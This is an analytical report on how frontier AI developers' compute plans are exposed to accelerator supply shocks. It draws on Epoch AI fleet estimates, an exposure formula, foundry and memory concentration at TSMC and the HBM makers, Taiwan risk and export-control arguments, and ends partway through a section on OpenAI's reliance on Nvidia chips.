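# How exposure to accelerator supply shocks varies across frontier AI developers

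## AI accelerators and how to measure a developer's exposure

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, depend on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running those models. Different developers depend on different chips. Suppose Nvidia, whose accelerators supply most of the world's AI computing, shipped its next accelerator two quarters late. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips that it rents from cloud companies, so the delay would affect nearly all the computing capacity it had planned to add in those six months. Google DeepMind mainly uses chips that its parent company designs, so most of its expansion would go ahead.

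A reported delay at Nvidia may already be a real case of a supply shock, meaning a sudden fall in the accelerators delivered or a sudden rise in their price. In July 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed an assessment by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that Kyber, the cabinet intended for Nvidia's coming Rubin Ultra chips, had slipped to 2028 because of trouble with a circuit board inside it. Nvidia denied this, and *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cited suppliers in Taiwan who thought a change to the chip roadmap unlikely. In November, Nvidia told investors that its roadmap was on track and that Vera Rubin, the generation before Rubin Ultra, had shipped. If the delay is real, buyers who had not planned for it face a supply shock.

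### What accelerators do

An AI model consists of billions of numbers or more, and running it mostly means multiplying tables of those numbers together. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an accelerator does thousands at once and has fast memory beside it to supply the numbers. *Topic Overview* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, puts the price at tens of thousands of dollars per chip and finds that demand still exceeds supply. Very few factories can make the processors or the memory.

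A chip family is the set of accelerators from one designer that share a software stack. The five relevant families are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), AMD's Instinct, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, these designers account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Grouping chips by family is useful because a developer can usually swap one Nvidia chip for another with little trouble, whereas moving a model from Nvidia to TPU takes engineering work.

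Developers use accelerators for training, research and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters until it performs well, and a single large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. Research consists of many smaller experiments that help developers decide what to train. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Training and research together make up a developer's R&D compute. In 2024, OpenAI used more of its compute for R&D than for inference, and experiments took a larger share of it than final training runs did. In 2025, it divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference.

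The split matters in a shortage because a developer can move chips from research to keep its products running, though this slows progress on its next model. It can reassign only chips that it controls. Microsoft, for example, has sold access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, using chips that may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet and that OpenAI could not have moved to research.

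### Who designs a chip, who owns it and who uses it

News reports often don't distinguish between the companies that design, own and use chips. For example, Nvidia designed the chips in the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, SpaceX owns them, and Anthropic has used them under a rental agreement since May 2026.

Custom chips partly combine these roles. According to Epoch AI's work on chip components, Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon's Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with help from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Google and Amazon own most of the chips they design and rent out some of them. Both also remain large customers of Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that they, together with Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025.

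The number of chips a developer owns is therefore a poor measure of the computing capacity it can use. Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to the TPU. But about half of Google's machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and sells access to Google's own models. DeepMind probably used about a third of the chips Google had bought. By contrast, counting owned chips would understate the capacity OpenAI can use, because it owned almost none.

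*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats ties of this kind as a network, with an arrow from each supplier to the organisation it supplies. A stoppage can spread to every organisation downstream. Which developers it reaches depends on which role in the chain fails. For example, a flaw in a chip's design affects every user of that chip, whoever owns it, while a dispute between a cloud company and one customer affects only that customer.

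### Counting different chips in one unit

A fleet of TPUs and a fleet of Nvidia GPUs need a common unit before anyone can compare them. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which takes as its yardstick the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the recipe:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

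"8-bit" refers to numbers stored in eight binary digits, a low-precision format that leading developers now use widely for both training and inference. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 performs about 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100e. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, and Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's, counts as about 2.5.

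H100e's weakness is that it measures only peak arithmetic, taken from a specification sheet. When a model answers a user, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A large model must also be split across many chips, which exchange results as they go. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls a comparison of operations alone "only half the story" for this reason. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) builds an index for inference that adds memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The newest chips have evidently improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic. A developer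 that lost a shipment of them would therefore lose more of its ability to serve users than the H100e figure suggests.

The comparison has to use H100e because it is still the only unit in which anyone has estimated the fleets of all the large American developers.

### How much computing capacity each developer uses

Developers rarely publish chip counts. The best public figures are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group derived them from electrical power, spending and chip sales.

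The main evidence for OpenAI is its power capacity, and it is the only one of the five to have published this over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To turn gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions in any year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales slightly earlier. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when H100s made up 60% of Nvidia's sales by power draw and the older A100 made up 40%, the model would count 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s. It then uses the power draw of each server to calculate the number of chips. The estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e. OpenAI's gigawatts may cover the computing equipment alone or the whole building with its cooling, and the model assigns a 90% probability to the equipment alone.

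Estimates based on power can be checked against spending. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025. Dividing its rate of spending at the end of the year by the going rental price gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the figure from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Given the large share of Trainium2 in Anthropic's fleet, that converts to about 1.19 million H100e. The memo put Anthropic's power at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain the gap. Judging by their size, two Amazon campuses alone probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to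 700,000 H100e, which also supports a high figure.

The calculation for Google and Meta starts from chip sales. Google had bought about 5 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which roughly 69% were running. DeepMind's share of the running chips was perhaps 46%, or 1.58 million H100e. The 46% is close to a guess, and the true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Meta's figure is uncertain for the same reason, since about half of its running chips select posts and advertisements for its social networks instead of serving its AI lab. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the easiest to estimate because most of its chips sat in two known data centres, whose size SpaceX has described to investors.

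| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI gets the intervals by running each model many times with different plausible inputs and discarding the lowest and highest 5% of results. The intervals for the top developers overlap so much that it is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more. The table comes from the launch announcement, and the documentation gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher median of 635,000. The data include no Chinese developers.

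These figures are also a year old, and the industry changes quickly. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e available by mid-2026, even after SpaceX had rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The table is therefore a more reliable guide to developers' relative computing capacity than to how much each has now.

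### Fleets, deliveries and exposure

A developer's fleet is the accelerators it can use today, whether it owns or rents them. Its planned additions are the accelerators it expects to receive over a stated period. Supply shocks affect the two very differently.

Chips already in a data centre keep working after a factory stops. They last for several years, and rental contracts often run for about five. A production shock therefore first slows the growth of computing capacity, and it does so after a delay because chips spend time in transit, storage and assembly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation if installation took one quarter. If production had stopped then, the other 4 million would have kept reaching data centres for a while.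 Installation problems can also delay new capacity without a production shock. In early 2025, overheating racks held up many deployments of Nvidia's GB200 for months, some after the cloud companies had taken delivery.

A cancelled rental has no such cushion. The chips go on running, for somebody else, and the developer loses working capacity at once.

Exposure is the share of its planned computing capacity that a developer would lack after a given shock. For shocks to deliveries, the measure is:

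**X = (1 − r) × (sum over chip families of w × s) × (1 − 1/G)**

- w is a family's share of the developer's planned additions, in H100e.
- s is the share of that family's deliveries that the shock removes.
- r is the part of the loss that the developer replaces from elsewhere.
- G is the planned growth of the fleet over the period, so that G = 4 means a fleet four times as large at the end.

This formula is a simple accounting tool made for this comparison. A developer that starts with a fleet of size F and plans to finish with G × F expects to add (G − 1) × F. For each chip family, the shock removes a fraction w × s of those additions, and the developer makes up a fraction r of the loss. The formula divides the remaining shortfall by the planned total, G × F. It ignores the retirement of old chips, which hardly matters when fleets are growing this fast.

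Suppose a shock halves deliveries of one accelerator family for a year and nothing replaces them. A developer with 1 million H100e plans to reach 4 million using that family alone. It receives only 1.5 million of the 3 million it expected, so it ends the year with 2.5 million, 37.5% below plan. A second developer has the same starting stock and target but planned to get only a third of its additions from the affected family. It ends the year 0.5 million short, or 12.5% below plan. A third relies on the family completely but plans to grow only from 1 million to 1.5 million. It ends the year 0.25 million short, or about 17% below plan.

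So diversification lowers exposure and fast growth raises it. The developers in the table were all growing fast. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, capacity grew about 4.5-fold at OpenAI, 5.7-fold at Anthropic and threefold at SpaceXAI. About 78% of OpenAI's year-end capacity was therefore less than a year old, compared with 82% of Anthropic's and 67% of SpaceXAI's. These percentages equal 1 − 1/G, where G is the growth factor, and are the largest share of capacity each developer could have lacked if every delivery had failed. The 2024 estimates are rough, especially Anthropic's, but even with a large error in them, most of each fleet would still be new.

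Estimating the effect of a late chip takes one more step, because the designer can keep selling the previous model and the buyer can use that instead. The move from the H100 to the GB200 illustrates the size of the loss. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 supplies 2.53 H100e for about 2,090 watts and an H100 supplies 1 for about 1,453, so a data centre with a fixed power supply would get 43% less capacity from the older chip. If the new chip comes two quarters late in a year of even deliveries, half the year's supply is cut by 43%, and s is about 0.22. With fourfold growth and no replacement, a developer that buys only from that chip family ends the year 16% short of plan, and one that takes a third of its additions from it ends 5% short.

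Public contracts and announcements give some idea of w and G, though Cen and colleagues caution that public documents omit private deals. The hardest input to estimate is r, because it depends on which other developers are also short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so if only one of them were short, it might find a lot to rent. If a shock hit all five, they would bid against each other for the same chips. The market was tight even without such a shock in the first months of 2026, when the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30%.

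The formula does not cover cancelled rentals, which need a separate calculation. A developer that loses a fifth of its fleet to a cancellation is immediately 20% short of plan. If the fleet was due to quadruple by the end of the year and the additions still arrive as planned, the shortfall shrinks to 5% by then. Growth therefore makes it easier to recover from a lost contract, provided that the developer can get through the first few months, even though it makes the developer more vulnerable to a factory stoppage.

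## The factories and memory makers that every developer shares

The exposure formula treats each chip family separately, which works for a fault in one chip's design but not for many manufacturing problems. A design fault could halve Nvidia's deliveries without affecting Google's TPU, but a problem at TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) could affect both, along with AMD's and Amazon's chips. TSMC is a foundry, meaning that it manufactures chips other firms design, and it makes nearly all leading accelerators. The same three companies supply the memory for these accelerators. Huawei's Ascend, which Chinese foundries now make, is the main exception.

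### From design to server

Nvidia's Rubin, the accelerator in the Vera Rubin systems that began shipping in 2026, goes through five production stages and shares suppliers with rival chips at each one.

Rubin starts as a layout that engineers draw with specialised software. Three companies hold 74% of the market for this software, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration in each part of the AI supply chain. Engineers fit the layout to one foundry's manufacturing process, so Nvidia can't send the same files to another foundry if the first is full.

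TSMC then prints the layout on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, called N3. The number labels a manufacturing generation and no longer measures anything on the chip. Epoch AI estimates that a finished N3 wafer costs about $20,000. TSMC cuts each wafer into rectangular dies and tests them. Between 50% and 85% usually pass, and large dies fail more often than small ones. Google's TPUv7, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's recent Instinct chips come from the same family of N3 lines.

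High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the processor dies and consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other to feed the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all the HBM that these chip families use. In a statement quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*, TSMC lists HBM base dies, the bottom layer of each stack, among the products that use its 3-nanometre (N3) technology. A shortage of N3 wafers can therefore also cause a shortage of memory.

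Advanced packaging joins dies and memory stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), they sit side by side on a thin, very densely wired layer, which is mounted on a base that connects it to a circuit board. Nearly all high-end accelerators use CoWoS. A failed package is expensive because the die and memory inside it are scrapped too.

Finally, contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta build the accelerators into servers and racks. The other parts of a rack face the same bottlenecks as the accelerators, as Chiam, Xie and Wang point out in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026), a SemiAnalysis report. The ordinary processors and network switches in a Vera Rubin rack also come from N3 lines. Each of those processors has 1,536 gigabytes of conventional memory attached, three times as much as in the previous generation, so a data centre can have all its accelerators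 and still be waiting for memory.

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's wafers about ten weeks before the designer sells the chip, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. So if the wafer plants stopped, the packaging lines would keep producing finished accelerators for roughly ten weeks.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of how far a few companies dominate a market is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of all market shares, in per cent:

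**HHI = (share of company 1)² + (share of company 2)² + …**

If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Four equal companies give 2,500 and a monopoly gives 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same value.

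Akimitsu's calculations, published in August 2026 from 2025 market shares, give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,174 for HBM and 8,100 for advanced packaging, compared with 1,410 for cloud computing. The HBM market is as concentrated as one split equally among 2.4 companies. The largest memory maker has about 57% of it, and shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would give exactly 4,174. The packaging figure is the square of TSMC's 90% share. Akimitsu leaves out the other 10% because the source doesn't divide it by company, but the index would rise only to 8,200 even if one firm held all of it.

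By these numbers, a buyer that loses its supplier has very few others to turn to. The numbers don't measure whether those others have anything to sell or whether their product is good enough. HBM has three suppliers, but for the fastest chips the real number in early 2026 may have been nearer two, both South Korean. Nvidia wants the newest type, HBM4, to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, and Chiam and colleagues found Micron lagging behind the other two in meeting such demands.

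The index also doesn't show whether a supply shock would bring higher prices or a shortage of chips. Akimitsu uses the standard result that a small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to that input's share of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, memory made up 63% of the big designers' spending on chip components, and packaging made up 15%. A 20% rise in HBM prices would therefore add nearly 13% to component costs, while a 20% rise in packaging prices would add 3%. Designers could easily pay more for packaging, but there may be none to buy, and a finished die and its memory are useless without it.

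### How the designers divide wafers, packaging and memory

Epoch AI estimated how much of each input went into the chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025. It started from the number of chips sold, worked out what each contains, allowed for manufacturing time and unsold stock, and compared the total with world supply.

| Input, 2025 | Nvidia | Google, AMD and Amazon together | Other buyers or unused |
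|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers (3- and 5-nanometre) | 7.4% | about 3% | about 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 58.5% | about 28% | about 13% |
| HBM, by value | 69.3% | about 21% | about 10% |

AI chips took most of the packaging and memory but only a tenth of the wafers. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four designers combined. So in 2025 TSMC could, in principle, have freed up wafers for more accelerators by making fewer phone chips, but there was no comparable pool of other customers to take packaging or HBM from.

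The tightest constraint shifted during 2025 from CoWoS packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The four designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter, but TSMC expanded quickly and their share fell to 84% by the last quarter. Their share of world HBM supply rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025. Newer chips carry far more HBM, with 288 gigabytes on Nvidia's B300 compared with 80 on the H100. Export rules had also cut off most Chinese buyers at the end of 2024, which left more HBM for American companies.

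The quarterly figures are shaky because they depend on guesses about Nvidia's inventory, but the yearly ones are firmer. The market researcher TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure.

### The shortage of 2026

Wafers became scarce in 2026 even though AI had used few of them the year before. Chiam and colleagues attribute this to the designers all moving to one process at about the same time. Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, came from TSMC's older 5-nanometre family. Nvidia moved to N3 with Rubin, Google with TPUv7 and Amazon with Trainium3. AMD already used N3, and Meta's own accelerator, made in much smaller numbers, followed a similar path. In SemiAnalysis's model, AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting the processors and network chips that go with the accelerators. TSMC reportedly told both Nvidia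 and Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, that it could not make as many chips as they wanted.

TSMC can't add production lines quickly because it has run out of clean rooms. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson traces the shortage to the company's investment, which fell in both 2023 and 2024 even though ChatGPT had already set off a rush to build data centres. Caution made sense for TSMC because nearly all of a foundry's costs are plants and machines, which it must keep paying for if customers leave. But a plant takes two to three years to build, so the investment decisions of those years determined the supply of wafers in 2026. Thompson complains that TSMC protected itself against empty factories by leaving its customers exposed to a chip shortage.

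TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, discounts what customers tell him about their needs. He told analysts on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he believes each customer is honest about its own needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Several companies may be planning to win the same business, and their combined orders would then exceed what the market can absorb. Even so, TSMC raised its investment for the year from a range of $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion on that July call. Almost none of that spending will produce chips before 2028.

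Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing and that wafers had become the main constraint. But in July, TSMC's Wei described packaging capacity as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Both may be right, since TSMC plans its packaging around the number of wafers it expects to have, and there is little spare capacity in either.

TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report on its October results. Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow in the longer run, since customers keep raising their requests while TSMC builds, as 郑 (2026) reported from the same occasion in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reported that advanced capacity was still short of demand in late November. TSMC sells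 wafers, so it has an interest in describing demand as strong. But Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, which have less reason to exaggerate the shortage, had also told their investors that they could not get enough computing capacity.

Memory is also in short supply, and HBM production worsens the shortage for buyers of conventional memory. A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of conventional memory, and the ratio is approaching four with HBM4, so converting production lines to HBM reduces the total supply of memory. Conventional memory prices rose so much in early 2026 that it became about as profitable as HBM under existing contracts, or more so. That removed memory makers' reason to convert more lines, and Chiam and colleagues expect accelerator designers to have to pay more for additional HBM, most visibly in the contracts for 2027.

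Memory has become so profitable that Wei told analysts he was jealous of one memory company's gross margin of 86%, meaning that production costs took only 14% of its revenue. TSMC's own margin was about 68%.

Higher component costs have reached the companies that build data centres. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planned capital spending of $190 billion for its 2026 financial year includes about $25 billion for higher component prices. Meta raised its spending range by $10 billion for the same reason. If Microsoft's figure is right, about 13% of its budget will go to higher prices rather than additional capacity. For a company that could not raise its budget, this would be a supply shock even if every order arrived on time. Not all of the increase comes from HBM, because servers also contain ordinary memory and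 storage.

### Who gets scarce capacity

TSMC mostly divides its wafer supply through talks with customers rather than by auction, balancing ordinary processors, Nvidia's GPUs and the cloud companies' own accelerators. C.C. Wei told analysts that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase and that TSMC needs them to succeed. Allocating supply this way gives TSMC a lot of power over its customers. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert that power more openly on the October call.

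Phone and computer makers have fared worst. AI chips are large and need complicated packaging, so TSMC earns more from each one, and AI has driven most of its growth. The AI companies have also committed to buying years of computing capacity, which makes their suppliers' orders look safe. But TSMC also checks the progress of data centres, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips won't end up in storage. A designer whose customers have nowhere to install more chips presumably has a weaker claim on wafers.

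Taking wafers from phones can help AI designers only up to a point. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 would make about 0.7 million more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPUv7s. Those TPUs would equal about 3.5 million H100e, twice OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, but they would also need memory. Making a quarter fewer consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM takes three times the wafer area for the same capacity, so the wafers used for that memory would make only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of the demand, even if the makers could convert their lines in time. SemiAnalysis expects consumer shipments to fall by 10–15%, which would free much less.

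Memory makers sell HBM mainly through contracts that fix prices and volumes ahead of time, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold out their 2025 production. A large buyer can offer to pay in advance, which helps the supplier finance new production lines and gives the buyer a claim on their output. Such terms are seldom public, but Nvidia said it was "ordering to secure long lead-time components", and its share of world HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025.

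The order in which suppliers serve their customers has a large effect on who bears a shock. Suppose HBM output fell by 10%. If the makers cut every customer equally, each chip family would lose 10%. If Nvidia's contracts protected it completely, the other buyers, who have only 31% of the market, would bear the whole loss and get about a third less memory. In the exposure formula, s would then be zero for Nvidia's chips and about 0.33 for TPU, Trainium and Instinct. Nobody outside the companies knows which contracts would hold, and the real outcome would probably lie in between. A developer that had added TPUs to protect itself from trouble at Nvidia could end up further down the queue for memory.

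TSMC allots wafers to Nvidia, Nvidia allots chips to cloud companies, and most AI developers rent chips from those companies instead of ordering from TSMC themselves. Developers without a long contract are served last. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis asked every specialised AI cloud company it knew for a small cluster of chips and found that all their chips were taken.

### What could replace Taiwan

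Everything above concerns a supply chain that is running normally. If Taiwan's plants stopped, very little could take their place in the first year.

Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip fabrication at 92%. TSMC's plants elsewhere are mostly still under construction. Its first Arizona plant makes chips on a 4-nanometre process, which is recent enough for Nvidia's Blackwell but not for Rubin. TSMC announced the plant in 2020 with a planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, about 6% of what Epoch AI estimates TSMC produced on its 3- and 5-nanometre processes in late 2025.

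That 6% comes to 240,000 wafers a year. The four big designers used about 370,000 wafers for accelerators in 2025, so the Arizona plant could have covered almost two thirds of that year's accelerators if it had made nothing else. But Thompson notes that chips from Arizona have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, so a stoppage in Taiwan would leave most of them as unpackaged wafers.

No 3-nanometre plant outside Taiwan will add to supply in 2026. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call, the company's second Arizona plant is to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027 and a plant in Japan in 2028. TSMC is adding two more 3-nanometre plants in Taiwan over the same period. Across all its advanced processes and packaging, it plans 13 new plants in Taiwan in the coming years and five or six abroad, so the amount of output that depends on the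 island will grow even as production elsewhere expands.

Samsung and Intel are the other candidates. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below, with a plausible range of 85–95%. All other manufacturers together could therefore replace only about a ninth of TSMC's output, even if they dropped their current customers. They also couldn't use the existing chip designs. Wei says it takes about five years to go from choosing a foundry to producing in volume. He has an interest in making TSMC seem hard to leave, and some customers are already preparing alternatives. Tesla is developing two of its chips for both Samsung and TSMC, according to Chiam and colleagues, and Samsung has begun to supply Nvidia's data-centre business. A designer that pays for two versions in advance could switch much faster than one that starts after a disaster.

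Packaging is easier to move than wafer production. Nvidia has used the American company Amkor to package H200 chips, and Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's packaging technology, EMIB, to different degrees. TSMC welcomes this because packaging done elsewhere lets it sell more wafers. Outside packaging could grow sooner than any other alternative to Taiwan, and it would also make Arizona's wafers usable.

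New plants take years to add supply. TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona site in late 2024, more than four years after announcing it. The estimate of two to three years from C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, covers only construction. Developing a new process, building the capacity and bringing it to full output takes more than five years.

In April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, stopped TSMC's lines. The company had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours and estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion, less than half a per cent of that quarter's revenue. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion. Losses of that size would barely affect any developer's deliveries. A blockade or an attack, by contrast, could cut off power, materials and shipping for months, or destroy machines that take years to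 replace.

### Would Chinese dependence on TSMC prevent an attack?

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Thompson argues that American export policy increases the danger to TSMC, the opposite of what its supporters intend.

Thompson's argument starts from the possibility that advanced AI will give whoever has it an overwhelming military advantage. If only the United States had such AI, China would badly want to take it away. A country could not easily take away a rival's nuclear weapons, but AI depends on factories within range of Chinese missiles, and China could destroy them without invading. If China relied on the same factories, destroying them would cut off its own supply. Thompson therefore favours selling Nvidia chips to China and letting Huawei and other Chinese companies buy from TSMC. He would still ban the sale of chipmaking machines to Chinese foundries,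 because China would no longer need Taiwan's chips if it could make its own advanced ones.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for export controls at Davos in January 2026. He called selling advanced chips to China a big mistake and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". On this view, the chips themselves are the military advantage, so selling them is certain to benefit China, while any restraint in return is uncertain.

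The disagreement is partly about how long China's dependence would last. If China bought several million accelerators and then attacked TSMC, it would keep its fleet for years while both sides lost new supply. Dependence would deter an attack most when China had few chips in stock and needed a steady flow, which is hard to combine with generous sales. Supporters of controls can add that China is building its own chip industry anyway, so any dependence would be temporary. Thompson's side can answer that cutting off Chinese companies gives them a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers, which weakens the dependence sooner.

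A larger uncertainty is whether chips would decide the matter. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and China's leaders might accept the loss of the factories for reasons unrelated to AI. Thompson's argument is strongest in the extreme case he describes, where AI is about to give one country a decisive lead. It is much less useful for predicting what would happen in a crisis with other causes.

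Thompson also doesn't expect fear of war to move chip production out of Taiwan. Companies rarely pay for insurance against a disaster that may never come. He thinks they are more likely to invest in Samsung or Intel when they count the revenue they are already losing because TSMC can't make enough chips.

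## OpenAI: a rented fleet built mostly on Nvidia chips

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rents nearly all its computing capacity from cloud companies, so a shortage of Nvidia chips would affect it through those companies' orders. Until 2026, almost all of that capacity ran on Nvidia chips. OpenAI is also growing so fast that a delay of a few months would leave it far behind its plan.

### Why a short delay costs so much

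OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, to 1.74 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew 17-fold over two years. Part of the 2025 increase came from more power, which roughly tripled from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. The rest came from newer chips that do more computing per watt. OpenAI had about 640,000 H100e per gigawatt at the end of 2024 and 917,000 a year later.

OpenAI's growth depends on getting newer generations of chips as well as enough chips. In Epoch AI's model, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had about three chips from Nvidia's older Hopper generation for every two Blackwells, but the Blackwells supplied over 60% of the capacity because each counts for about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e). If OpenAI had filled the 1.3 gigawatts it added that year with H100s, it would have finished the year with roughly 1.3 million H100e, about a quarter less than in the model,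 even if every data center had opened on time.

A simple calculation gives the cost of a general delay. Suppose a fleet grows steadily by a factor of G each year, and from some date every delivery arrives d years late. Once the delay has worked through, the fleet is always the size it should have been d years earlier:

**shortfall = 1 − G^(−d)**

| Growth in a year | Everything 3 months late | Everything 6 months late |
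|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10% | 18% |
| 3-fold | 24% | 42% |
| 4.5-fold (OpenAI in 2025) | 31% | 53% |

These are the losses if nothing arrives in the meantime. If only Nvidia's newest chip is late and OpenAI can take the previous model instead, the loss is smaller, at 16% in the earlier example of a two-quarter delay.

That 16% may be too low for OpenAI's products. According to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report on OpenAI's own chip, power currently limits OpenAI, rather than money or floor space. The report puts the inference output per megawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin at 5.4 times the GB200's. The comparison uses GB200 results from 2025, when the GB200's software was still immature, so Rubin's true advantage is probably smaller. Even so, a company with a fixed power supply would lose far more inference if Rubin were late than a count of H100e suggests.

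Growth has not slowed much. Outside forecasts collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI at 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. With better chips, that would give it about four times as much computing capacity as a year earlier. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts.

### From Nvidia to OpenAI by way of the cloud

OpenAI has rented its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a younger company that specialises in renting out AI chips. These companies buy the chips from Nvidia and install them. OpenAI added Google as a supplier in 2025 and signed with Amazon in February 2026.

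Delays can occur because Nvidia ships chips late or because the building isn't ready when they arrive. In May 2025 CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took weeks. At OpenAI's 2025 growth rate, each month saved was equivalent to about 12% of its fleet.

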